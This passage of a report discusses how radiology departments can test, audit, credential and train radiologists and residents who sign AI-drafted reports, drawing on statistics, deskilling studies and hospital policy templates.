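For other scores, the interval is (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where p is the share of errors caught, n is the number of errors and z is 1.96.

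With a pass mark, this uncertainty leads to wrong decisions. If the pass mark is 18 out of 20, a reviewer who would catch 75% of errors in the long run still has about a 9% chance of passing, while one who would catch 90% has about a 32% chance of failing. The table compares alternatives.

| Test | Chance that a 75% reviewer passes | Chance that a 90% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 errors, pass mark 18 | 9% | 32% |
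| 20 errors, pass mark 17 | 23% | 13% |
| 20 errors, pass mark 18, one resit with new cases | 17% | 10% |
| 100 errors, pass mark 90 | Under 0.1% | 42% |
| 100 errors, pass mark 85 | 1% | 4% |

These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that every error is equally hard to catch and that a reviewer doesn't improve between attempts. They do show that lowering the pass mark or allowing a resit passes more good reviewers but also more weak ones. Putting more errors in the test makes it less likely to fail good reviewers or pass weak ones, but only if the pass mark is below the catch rate the department hopes for. A reviewer who catches 90 of 100 errors has a much narrower interval, about 83% to 94%, but with a pass mark of 90 she would have failed if she had missed one more.

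Harmful changes are just as uncertain. Three in 30 correct drafts is 10%, with an interval from about 3% to 26%.

A longer test would help, but one with 100 wrong drafts and 150 correct ones would take each reviewer about 11 hours. Reviewers could instead take five tests of 50 drafts each over a year or two, and the department could pool each reviewer's results. Pooling assumes that the reviewer's ability and the tool's typical errors stay about the same, which becomes less likely over time.

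If the test contains 100 errors, the department should also set a minimum score for omissions. Otherwise, a reviewer could miss 15 of 40 omissions and still score 85. NIOSH requires B Readers to pass each subject for a similar reason.

If 20 radiologists together caught 360 of 400 errors, the department would know that its overall detection rate on this kind of test was probably around 87% to 93%. This pooled result would help the department judge the training, but not identify the two or three radiologists who were struggling.

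For a small department, a provisional pass is probably the best option. Reviewers who score 18 or more could sign alone, those who score 15 to 17 could sign only after a colleague has read the images, and those who score below 15 could be sent back for more practice. A reviewer with a true rate of 90% would score below 15 only about 1% of the time. One with a true rate of 75% would be placed in the supervised group 53% of the time and sent back for more practice 38% of the time. The supervised reviewers would then take another test with new cases.

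The Pap smear rules similarly require anyone who fails to retake the test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide training and re-examine all the person's slides until she passes a 20-slide test. After a third, she must stop examining slides until she has completed at least 35 hours of education and passed another 20-slide test.

No study described here establishes what detection rate is safe, so 90% and 75% are only examples. One way to choose a pass mark for omissions is to have several colleagues read the same images without drafts. If they find 85% of the abnormalities that the drafts omit, a reviewer who adds only 60% of them is probably doing worse than she would without the software.

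### Why the edit rate misleads

Once reviewers begin signing, how often they change the drafts is the easiest thing to measure, and the American College of Radiology suggests monitoring it. But even a count limited to genuine corrections can hide a serious problem. For example, radiologists at two hypothetical hospitals could each correct 2% of drafts when only one hospital has such a problem.

| Per 10,000 drafts | Hospital A | Hospital B |
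|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 250 (2.5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Errors corrected | 200 (80% of them) | 200 (40% of them) |
| Errors signed | 50 | 300 |

The correction rate is the tool's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate, so neither can be worked out from the correction rate alone. Hospital B sends out six times as many wrong reports as Hospital A, but their monitoring figures are identical. A change over time is just as ambiguous. If corrections fall from 2% to 1%, the tool may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking carefully.

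The tool's error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters accepted AI reports in 70.5% of their assessments and radiologists' reports in 73.3%. By that standard, far more than 5% of drafts would need changes.

### Second reads of a random sample

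To separate the two rates, the department has to find the errors that reviewers did not correct. It could select 500 signed reports at random and have a second radiologist read the images. She would see the request and earlier films, but not the draft or the signed report. If her reading differs from the signed report in a way that matters to the patient, a third radiologist decides which is right without knowing who wrote which.

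The department then compares the original draft and the signed report with the agreed answer. If the draft was wrong and the signed report is right, the reviewer caught the error. If both are wrong, she missed it, and if only the signed report is wrong, she made a harmful change. This works only if the system keeps a copy of the unedited draft.

A sample of 500 should contain about 12 or 13 wrong drafts at Hospital A, with two or three errors remaining in the signed reports, and about 25 wrong drafts at Hospital B, with about 15 errors remaining. The two hospitals would rarely look alike by chance. At Northwestern's average of 189 seconds for a report without a draft, the second reads would take about 26 hours. The department should do them soon after signing, so that it can correct any error while the correction may still help the patient.

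The second radiologist needs to be blinded because people respond to an opinion partly according to its source. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

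The second radiologist can miss errors even when she is blinded. If she missed 30% of the 15 errors signed at Hospital B, the audit would find 10 or 11. The audit therefore probably undercounts signed errors.

The sample has to be random too. Reviewing only the cases where the radiologist disagreed with the AI would miss every AI error she accepted. Software can select suspicious reports for an extra check. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025), a three-step method reduced the reports needing human review from 192 to 88 out of 1,000, without detecting fewer errors. But reports selected this way can't show how common errors are overall.

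Second reads are much less useful for judging individuals. A sample of 500 reports across 20 reviewers gives 25 each, which at Hospital B would include one or two wrong drafts. To see how one radiologist handled 20 wrong drafts, the department would need about 400 second reads of her work, or roughly 21 hours. At Hospital A, where errors are rarer, it would need 800 second reads, or about 42 hours.

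### Planting errors in live work

A department could get results faster by seeding errors into the drafts that radiologists review every day. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Radiologists wouldn't know which drafts had been altered, so the results would show how they work when they aren't taking a test.

Planting errors in real patients' reports creates a risk that a radiologist will sign one. If a department altered 1% of 10,000 drafts and its radiologists caught 80% of the planted errors, they would sign 20 reports with planted errors. The software could stop each of these reports before release and reveal the error, but that safeguard would have to work every time. Even when it worked, it would delay the report, which could matter to a patient with a pneumothorax. Radiologists might also reasonably object to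 their employer deliberately giving them false information about patients.

The gain for individual assessment would be small as well. A hundred planted errors among 20 reviewers is only five each.

It would be safer to put old, anonymised examinations into the worklist under test identities, and block their reports from leaving the department, than to alter drafts for patients who are waiting for treatment. Each test case would take a few minutes of reporting time, and some radiologists would notice that the patient had no real record, but this still seems the better choice. A department should tell its reviewers in advance that such cases will appear, but not when.

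### What to do with the results

Many radiology departments already hold peer-learning meetings, where colleagues discuss mistakes to learn from them. The American College of Radiology recommends using existing peer-review or peer-learning programmes to review harm that may be related to AI, and the RCR recommends discussing AI errors at its equivalent, the radiology events and learning meeting. A missed pneumothorax from the audit would be a good case to discuss at these meetings and later add to the practice set.

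These meetings depend on people admitting mistakes, which they may stop doing if they could lose the right to sign drafts as a result. It makes sense to keep the meetings separate from decisions about who may sign. Colleagues can bring errors to the meeting without the reviewer's name attached, and the signing decisions can rely on the test and the random audit.

Hospitals already decide which kinds of work each doctor may do, through a process called privileging, and American hospitals commonly have colleagues observe or review a new doctor's first cases. A hospital could treat signing one tool's drafts as such a privilege and grant it to a radiologist after she passes the test and completes her supervised cases.

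A hospital should be slow to withdraw a reviewer's signing privilege because of an audit alone. Suppose all 20 reviewers at Hospital B are equally good and each signs an error in 3% of reports. In an audit of 25 reports per person, each reviewer has about a 17% chance of having two or more signed errors, so three or four of the 20 would probably have that many by chance. Retesting a reviewer who has two errors on a new set of drafts, while a colleague reads her images, would be fairer than suspending her.

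## Protecting trainees' ability to read without AI

The tests for reviewers assume that a radiologist learned to read images before using the software. That is true of nearly every consultant today, but it will be less true of residents starting now. A resident learns to find a small pneumothorax largely by reporting hundreds of ordinary chest X-rays, and a drafting tool takes over much of that work. Elnaeem warns that ultrasound trainees who learn only with AI assistance may never gain the unaided competence they need to recognise when the AI is wrong.

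Many residents will spend their careers reviewing AI output, so keeping them away from AI wouldn't solve this problem. Residencies have to decide how much residents should read without AI before they start using it, and they have little evidence to guide that decision.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it, or learning it wrong

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review in the New England Journal of Medicine (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), distinguishes three risks of handing complex reasoning to AI. Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill. "Never-skilling" is the failure to develop an essential skill. In "mis-skilling", the AI's errors or biases reinforce incorrect behaviour.

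A consultant who used to find small pneumothoraxes but now misses them when the software is down has lost a skill. A resident who has always had an AI draft may never have learned to search the top of the lung. Another resident may have read dozens of drafts that reported no pneumothorax on films with a faint white line, and concluded that such lines don't matter.

A hospital would need a different comparison to detect each problem. It could compare the consultant's unaided reading with her own earlier results. The first resident has no such baseline, so the programme would have to compare her with residents who reached the same stage before the software arrived. The second resident's overall score might be acceptable, so the programme would need to check whether her mistakes match the tool's. The best-known evidence covers only the consultant's problem and comes from outside radiology.

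### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting these growths in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

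Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the same winter that the centres introduced AI. The suspension freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas for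 that reason alone. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test his explanation.

One centre started with an unusually high detection rate of 39.7%, which then fell by 12.1 points. Some of that fall could be a return to normal after an exceptional result. Across the other three centres, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

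Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced, though this difference could also be chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully, with the AI only partly making up for it. In their reply to letters about the study, its lead researchers say it was designed to generate hypotheses, and that seems the right way to use it.

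In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether any effect lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. This time, the researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

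| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group's performance differed clearly from its starting level. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, which falls below that interval, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies measured different things.

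The results may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wonders whether they had just changed their habits. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a hospital could probably correct a habit faster than it could rebuild a skill.

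The Norwegian trial is less reassuring about beginners. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. After adjustment for differences between patients, the group's detection rate in that phase was about the same as at the start, about 17 months earlier. We don't know whether these doctors would have improved in that time without AI.

### What is known about radiology residents

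A search found no study that followed radiology residents over the long term and then tested how well they read without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study in all of medicine, the Polish one. So nobody knows whether residents who train with AI drafts read worse without AI than their predecessors, or by how much.

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which eight Italian residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays: 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request, and 50 with AI shown from the start. Their errors fell as AI support increased, and a measure of agreement between them rose by 22%. When AI was optional, they requested it in 70% of cases.

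The researchers assessed "deskilling" by checking whether residents followed the AI when its score was badly wrong, and reported that they generally did not. This is useful, but it measures automation bias rather than deskilling. The residents never returned to reading without AI after a long period with it, so the study can't show whether they lost skills or failed to gain them. An article in JMIR, a medical journal, contrasts the colonoscopy result with a study in which radiology residents' error rates improved with AI. In the article, Laurah Turner, an associate dean for AI in medical education, points out that the two aren't really comparable.

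In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten Romanian residents read 112 mammography examinations unaided and record a category for each breast. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images again with the AI's output and their own first answers. They changed 9.7% of their 2,230 categories. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, the residents categorized 72.0% as suspicious on the first reading and 82.3% on the second. But no group reread the images without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look itself.

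AI can also be a teaching aid. Li and colleagues describe a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with computer assistance or with an expert. Afterwards, the computer group scored 52 on average and the expert's group 54, compared with 38 for those who studied alone. With so few residents, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a blanket ban on AI in training would be unwise.

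Expecting AI support may also impair reading in the short term. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected such support. If residents also search less carefully when they know a draft is coming, hiding the draft may not be enough, and they would have to believe that their own reading counts.

### Hidden at first, then revealed

The Royal College of Radiologists' consultation draft advises trainees to read first without AI. It also describes an ideal setup in which the hospital's systems let a department hide the AI or switch it off for trainees at first review, then reveal it in a controlled way for learning and feedback.

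Whether a trainee can read an image before seeing the AI's marks depends on how the software saves them. Some formats keep the marks in a separate layer that the viewer can switch off. A "secondary capture" is a new picture with the marks burned in. A trainee who opens it sees a box around a nodule before she has looked for one. She can go back to the original image, but she already knows where the nodule is. The College warns that she can't "unsee" the marks, and that they may anchor her judgement and undermine her perceptual learning.

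The draft isn't consistent about this. Its technical appendix favours the newer formats but still calls secondary capture "currently acceptable". The appendix also calls for AI findings such as "haemorrhage" to appear in the worklist, so that radiologists can sort cases by them. A trainee could then see the AI's finding before opening the scan. A residency that follows the College's advice should therefore ask its suppliers to hide that column from trainees, along with the drafted text. If the software can produce only secondary captures, the department could ask whether the PACS can hold them back until the trainee has finished the first read.

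### Supervising what the trainee does with AI

Abdulnour and colleagues base their proposals on the supervisor's conversation with the learner. They call their method DEFT-AI, for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI. Hill spells out the steps in a set of teaching slides, *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*. The AAAAI (2026), an American society of allergy specialists, recommends the method to those who train its fellows.

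Suppose a resident has accepted an AI draft that missed a pneumothorax. Her supervisor would first ask what she had thought before she read the draft, to separate her reasoning from the software's output. He would then ask what on the image supports a pneumothorax and what counts against it. Next, he would have her compare her reading with the draft to find where they differed and which was right. He could then teach her to tell the edge of a lung from a fold of skin. Finally, they would agree on how she should use the tool on the next film.

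DEFT-AI addresses a weakness in the College's advice. Showing a trainee the AI's answer is useful feedback only if someone also tells her whether it was correct. If she spots a pneumothorax but the AI draft reports clear lungs, showing her the draft without comment could mis-skill her by teaching her to ignore the next pneumothorax.

The College's advice, in turn, makes up for a weakness in DEFT-AI. A resident can explain her reasoning only about a line she noticed, and after reading the draft she may not remember accurately what she had seen. A first read written before she opens the draft records what she noticed. None of the sources described here tests whether either method makes residents better readers, so the case for combining them rests on how each one works.

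### Which skills radiologists could give up

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study published under the same title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can attend to something else, as happened with calculators and autopilot. They argue that this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities needed when the automation is missing or misleading.

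Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, notes that CT and MRI had already made some of the skills for interpreting conventional X-rays less important. She sees little reason for radiologists to keep doing repetitive or computational tasks that AI can do reliably, but adds that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong.

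A residency can use her condition to decide which skills residents need to keep. A resident who can check both measurements of a lung nodule doesn't need to calculate its percentage growth between two scans by hand, because she would notice if the software reported that the nodule had doubled when it had barely changed. But she does need to be able to find a pneumothorax herself, because that is the only way to check a draft that omits one.

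Residencies should probably be more cautious about this than hospitals that employ only consultants. Residency graduates may later work in places with different AI or none, and even a well-equipped hospital can lose its software to a cyberattack. Joseph Cavallo of Yale, interviewed on *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026), wants residents to have an "ironclad" clinical foundation as well as experience with AI, and expects institutions to balance the two differently.

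### A rule for a residency

American accreditors leave that balance to each programme. The rule below is one way to set it. It applies separately to each type of examination, so a third-year resident might be reviewing AI-drafted chest X-ray reports while still learning to read brain MRI without AI. The stages and proportions are a judgement, because no study has compared alternatives.

| Stage | What she reads first without AI | When she sees the AI output | When she moves on |
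|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to read | Every case | After writing her own report | She meets the programme's standard for unaided reading |
| Learning to review | Every case | After recording her main findings; she then edits the draft | She passes the department's test for reviewers |
| Reviewing | One list in five | At once on the other lists, if that is how the department works | She keeps the unaided lists until she finishes training |

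An attending reads the images and signs the report at every stage. The AI still runs in the background on the unaided cases, and the resident and attending compare its output with the resident's reading before the report goes out, so patients still get any benefit it offers. If waiting could harm a patient, as with a suspected stroke at night, the resident should open the AI result immediately and mark the case as one she didn't read first.

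In the second stage, the resident can record her first read in one line, such as "small right pneumothorax, no effusion, heart normal". The reporting software should save this line with the time and lock it before showing the AI draft. If she then changes her mind, she picks a reason. Cîrlig and colleagues gave their residents three choices: the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI over their own judgement, or the reason was something else or unclear. A supervisor should talk with any resident who often picks the second.

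If each line takes 30 seconds, a day of 40 films adds 20 minutes. The supervisor can limit the DEFT-AI questions to the films on which the resident and the AI disagreed or she changed her reading. If she changes her mind about as often as the Romanian residents did, she would change about four readings a day.

**Setting the standard for unaided reading.** The locked first reads also measure a resident's ability to work without AI, with no extra testing. Suppose a resident records 1,000 of them in a few months, and 150 of the films show an important abnormality. If she found 135, her detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 84% to 94%. This estimate is much more precise than one from a test with 20 abnormal films. British programmes could add their on-call assessments, taken without AI. *Radiology AI training and assessment* discusses how AI might affect these assessments.

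Programmes can use earlier residents' work as a benchmark. Many teaching hospitals will have kept both the resident's preliminary report and the attending's final version from before AI was introduced. A programme can count how many important findings those residents missed and expect new residents at the same stage of training to do at least as well. The comparison isn't perfect, because an attending who now sees the AI's output may notice misses that nobody would have caught five years ago. The programme can correct for some of this by having an attending reread a sample of films from both periods without AI.

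The third stage includes unaided lists because van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals schedule practice with the AI off and audit performance with and without it separately. Making one list in five unaided is a guess at what a programme could sustain. If a resident's unaided detection rate falls while her results with AI drafts stay high, she should go back to reading every case before seeing the draft, at least until her unaided rate recovers.

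## Writing the hospital's policy

Tests for consultants and unaided lists for residents have little force until a hospital puts them in a policy that staff have to follow. *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), a fill-in document from the Kansas Health Institute (KHI), includes some clauses that a hospital could enforce and some that it couldn't. Under one clause, clinicians are to apply independent judgement and not defer to AI output without critical review. A radiologist who signs drafts after a two-second glance would still agree to that, and it would be hard to prove she had broken it. Under another, staff must complete training and get written approval before they use a high-risk tool, which a manager can quickly check by looking for the approval.

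A hypothetical department of 40 radiologists is about to adopt software that drafts full chest X-ray reports. It also employs four radiographers who write reports, hires locums (temporary doctors) for some nights, and sends weekend work to a teleradiology company, whose radiologists read the images remotely.

### Which tools the policy covers

A policy's definition of AI can easily leave out a drafting tool. *AI governance* (Vergara, Kanal and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Washington policy for tools that modify the images used to evaluate patients or perform computer-aided detection. Software that drafts the whole report doesn't clearly fit either description. Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) defines an AI tool partly as software that "can independently change its own analytical methods". Read literally, that excludes a model that changes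 only when the vendor updates it, although the policy also gives diagnostic tools as an example of AI.

The invented department could define AI more plainly as any software whose marks, scores, priorities or text a reporter can see before signing. This would include new features in old products, such as an impression-writing button added by an update to the dictation software. KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) warns that vendors don't always label such features as AI.

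KHI sorts AI uses into three tiers and puts radiology tools in the highest, even if they only flag or reorder cases. That works for a whole hospital, where the lowest tier includes grammar checks on internal documents, but nearly everything a radiology department uses falls in one tier. A finer scale can combine how much of the report the AI writes with how much a missed error would harm the patient.

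| What the AI produces | A missed error usually causes delay or inconvenience | A missed error could cause death or lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| A flag, mark or measurement | Grade 1 (leg length) | Grade 2 (bleeding on head CT) |
| An impression from dictated findings | Grade 1 (routine knee MRI) | Grade 2 (CT for suspected cancer) |
| A full draft | Grade 2 (a healing wrist fracture) | Grade 3 (emergency chest X-ray) |

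Grade 1 might require half an hour of instruction, and Grade 2 an hour or two of instruction and practice, then a short test. Grade 3 would require the full training sequence, the 50-draft test and the supervised live cases. The boundaries between grades are a matter of judgement, and KHI sensibly advises hospitals to choose the higher tier when in doubt. Under KHI's template, a hospital must reclassify a tool at once if its use expands to clinical decisions or becomes more automated. The department should also reclassify a tool if it starts with drafts for routine clinic films and later extends them to the emergency department.

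### Who may review

Everyone who reviews a Grade 3 tool's output should already be able to report the same type of examination without AI and should have passed the test on that tool.

There is little reason to exempt senior staff, though they may expect it. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) cites an experiment with 140 radiologists in which years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit from AI on chest X-rays. Hospitals already refuse similar exemptions in other work. A marked-up April 2026 version of the staff bylaws at San Francisco's public general hospital (ZSFG, 2026) requires proctoring, in which a colleague evaluates the doctor's early work, for every new privilege, with no exemption for board certification, experience or reputation.

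Some radiologists in the 140-person experiment did meaningfully worse with AI than without it. The policy should therefore let anyone write reports without AI drafts, including people who have passed the test.

The four radiographers would take the same test as the radiologists, but passing it wouldn't widen their scope of practice. A radiographer who reports only limb X-rays still couldn't sign an AI-drafted chest report.

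A department can also let some people edit drafts without signing them, as junior radiologists did in a trial described earlier, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025). The senior radiologists who sign would still need permission under this policy. An omission is just as hard to see in a draft that a colleague has already edited, though the draft may seem more trustworthy.

KHI points out that agency staff may miss a hospital's standard onboarding. A locum who arrives at 8 p.m. can't complete eight hours of training before reading her first film. She could either report without AI drafts, or bring a recent test result from another hospital that uses the same version of the AI tool and take a shorter local test.

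Under the simplest contract, the hospital would send the teleradiology company images without AI drafts. If the company's radiologists see drafts, each should pass the hospital's test, and the hospital should include their reports in its random audit. The American College of Radiology makes a practice's oversight bodies responsible for ensuring that credentialed users apply AI within their scope, so the department shouldn't rely on the company's assurance alone.

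These rules are much easier to enforce if the software can hide drafts from particular people. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied a programme to introduce chest AI in 66 English hospital trusts. One site didn't set access to its diagnostic system for each person, so it decided to keep a formal training log. Staff recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and the staff change more often. With a log, the invented department can identify an untrained reviewer only after she has signed, so it should ask whether access can be set for each person before it buys the tool.

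### Who grants permission and who withdraws it

Under KHI's guidance, the chief medical officer or a delegate authorises each user of a high-risk tool in writing, and nobody starts using the tool until their training record and authorisation are on file. In a department of 40, the delegate would probably be the head of radiology, who should decide from the test scores and the log of supervised cases. The clinician who campaigned for the tool shouldn't authorise its users, just as the American parameter keeps that person out of the governance group.

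KHI also offers hospitals the option of requiring a formal clinical privilege for "AI-assisted autonomous image reading" and for certain high-risk tools that write clinical notes. For drafts that a radiologist reviews, written permission may be enough, and it may be easier to withdraw. American hospitals generally have to report a doctor to a national data bank if they restrict her clinical privileges for more than 30 days over competence, and a manager might delay acting to avoid making that report. A hospital should ask its lawyers whether withdrawing written permission would also have to be reported.

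A radiologist who loses permission to use AI drafts should go back to reporting without them. Because the consequence is mild, the policy can let the radiologist in charge of the shift pause a colleague's permission the same day, for example after the colleague signs a draft with a serious error. The head of radiology would then have two weeks to arrange a retest and decide whether to restore the permission. KHI's sanctions go up to dismissal, which might be appropriate for someone who uses a colleague's login to get around a pause, but not for someone who missed a pneumothorax.

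Someone also needs the authority to turn the tool off for everyone. KHI gives that authority to the chief medical officer when patients may be at risk. Overnight, the on-call radiologist should have it, because they are more likely to be looking at the bad drafts.

### What to record

For each reviewer, the department needs to keep the tool and version, the date of the test, the detection rate, the rate of harmful changes, the name of the person who granted permission, and the expiry date. For each report, it needs to keep the unedited draft, the signed text, the software version, and the times when the reviewer opened and signed the report.

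The American College of Radiology advises against permanently storing AI output that a qualified user hasn't incorporated into the normal reporting process. A rejected draft that says "the lungs are clear" could mislead a doctor who finds it in the patient's record two years later. The department could keep AI drafts in a separate quality file and delete them on a fixed date, after taking legal advice on how long to keep them.

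Stock sentences in the patient's record can be risky too. KHI's sample wording states that the clinical decision "was made independently by the attending physician". This would often be untrue if the reporting system added it to every drafted report, because many reviewers would have read the draft before forming a view. The department could instead record that AI drafted the report and name the person who reviewed it.

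### What triggers retraining

| Trigger | Who has to notice | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The tool's named owner | The department compares both versions on stored images and retrains reviewers if the errors have changed |
| New scanner or patient group | The lead radiographer | Radiologists check a sample of drafts, then brief reviewers on any new weakness |
| Serious incident | The radiologist in charge of the shift | The reviewer may need a retest, and everyone sees the case |
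| Three months without reviewing a draft | The manager of the reporting system | The reviewer reads the updates and takes a short test |
| Twelve months since the last test | The manager of the permission list | Permission lapses until the reviewer passes a new test |

KHI's template includes refresher training after a new tool or major update, a change in the law, an AI-related incident, or an annual review that finds gaps. It doesn't list new scanners, long absences, or changes in the patient population as reasons to retrain staff, though a population change can prompt a review of the policy.

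The American College of Radiology wants manufacturers to provide release notes and notify customers before deploying new versions. A hospital should put both requirements in the contract, with perhaps 30 days' notice, because it can't hold a vendor to a professional society's advice.

The hospital also has to decide which updates are significant. The random audit's images are good for this because a second radiologist has already read them without the draft. The department can run the old and new versions on those images and compare the drafts. If the new version misses small pneumothoraxes that the old one reported, reviewers need to practise on those cases, even if the new version is more accurate overall.

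The three-month limit on absence is a guess. A radiologist who returns from a year's leave may read films as well as ever but have missed two versions of the software.

For the invented department, the core of the policy could be quite short:

> Only people with current permission on the permission list may sign a report that began as a draft from this tool. The reporting system hides drafts from everyone else. The head of radiology grants permission based on test scores and supervised cases. Permission lapses after 12 months, or earlier if a retraining trigger applies. The radiologist in charge of a shift may pause a colleague's permission, and the on-call radiologist may turn off the tool. Whoever does so must tell the head of radiology before the shift ends. Anyone may report without a draft, and the hospital may not set reading targets on the assumption that they use one.

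### What published programmes required

Hospitals have published more about testing software than about testing the people who review its output. According to *Rethink Imaging*, a podcast page from the vendor Imalogix, Penn Medicine tests a tool on past cases, tries it with a handful of users, and then rolls it out more widely before deciding whether to buy it. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes a similar sequence, followed by assessing the tool's value and continuing to monitor it.

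*Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes a stricter trial. Staff tested AI tools on 10,000 past cases, then ran a pilot in which the AI and a radiologist read each case independently and a senior radiologist settled differences. Full use began after three months, once agreement had passed 90%, followed by monthly audits.

A 90% agreement rate gives little protection against missing rare findings. If 1% of patients have a pneumothorax, software that misses all of them could still agree with radiologists about pneumothorax in 99% of cases. But a pilot like this also produces independent readings of local cases alongside the AI's output, which are needed to train reviewers. The invented department could save the cases where the two disagree for its practice and test sets.

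A large British teaching hospital built a separate image server for evaluating AI products, according to *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*. A similar server could also let reviewers practise on drafts that contain errors without changing a real patient's report.

Ramsay and colleagues studied ten of the 12 regional networks in the English chest programme. Eight of the ten trained "super users" who would then train their colleagues. In the sessions the researchers observed, the supplier's team demonstrated the highlighted areas, the bar showing the AI's confidence, and how to record agreement with the AI. They also emphasised that readers must finish their own assessment before opening the AI result. Some senior clinicians worried about who would be accountable for a missed condition. The training didn't address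 this, but a written policy could briefly state who is accountable.

The programme also ran late. NHS England expected the tools to enter clinical use from December 2023, but the first sites started in May 2024, and 43 of the 66 trusts had working tools by June 2025. A department that trained everyone for the original date might have had to retrain them, so departments should book training only when they have a firm start date.

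Staff at a Swedish hospital wanted in-house training for every user, according to *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*. One radiologist said somebody needs to show colleagues how the application looks and "what buttons to press". Reviewers need this instruction, but it won't teach them to notice when an AI draft omits a pneumothorax.

### What training 40 radiologists costs

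If each of the department's 40 radiologists trains for eight hours, the training takes 320 hours in total. If each draft saves a minute, a radiologist recovers her eight hours after 480 reports. The average saving in the Northwestern study was 29 seconds, with a margin of error of plus or minus 21.5 seconds. At that average she would need about 990 reports, and across the margin of error the number ranges from about 570 to 3,840.

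| Saving per report | Reports needed to recover eight hours | Working days at 40 drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds (assumed) | 480 | 12 |
| 50.5 seconds (top of the measured range) | About 570 | 14 |
| 29 seconds (measured average) | About 990 | 25 |
| 7.5 seconds (bottom of the range) | 3,840 | 96 |

Eight hours roughly covers the training sequence described earlier, including the colleague's time on supervised cases. It leaves out several other costs:

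- The 50-draft test takes each reviewer about 2 hours 15 minutes, or 90 hours in all.
- Preparing 122 cases for teaching, practice and testing takes about 13 hours if two radiologists read each image, before anyone inserts errors or settles disagreements.
- Two audits a year, each with 500 second reads, take about 52 hours.
- One significant update, with an hour of instruction and a new test for everyone, takes 130 hours.

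With these included, the first year takes about 605 hours, or 15 hours per radiologist. At a saving of 29 seconds a report, each radiologist would need to read about 1,880 drafted reports to save that much time. Someone who reads 40 drafted films on each of 220 working days would save about 71 hours in the year, far more than the 15 spent on training. Someone who does this one day a week would save only about 14 hours, slightly less than the training takes. The department should probably start with the radiologists who read the most chest X-rays and let the others continue without drafts.

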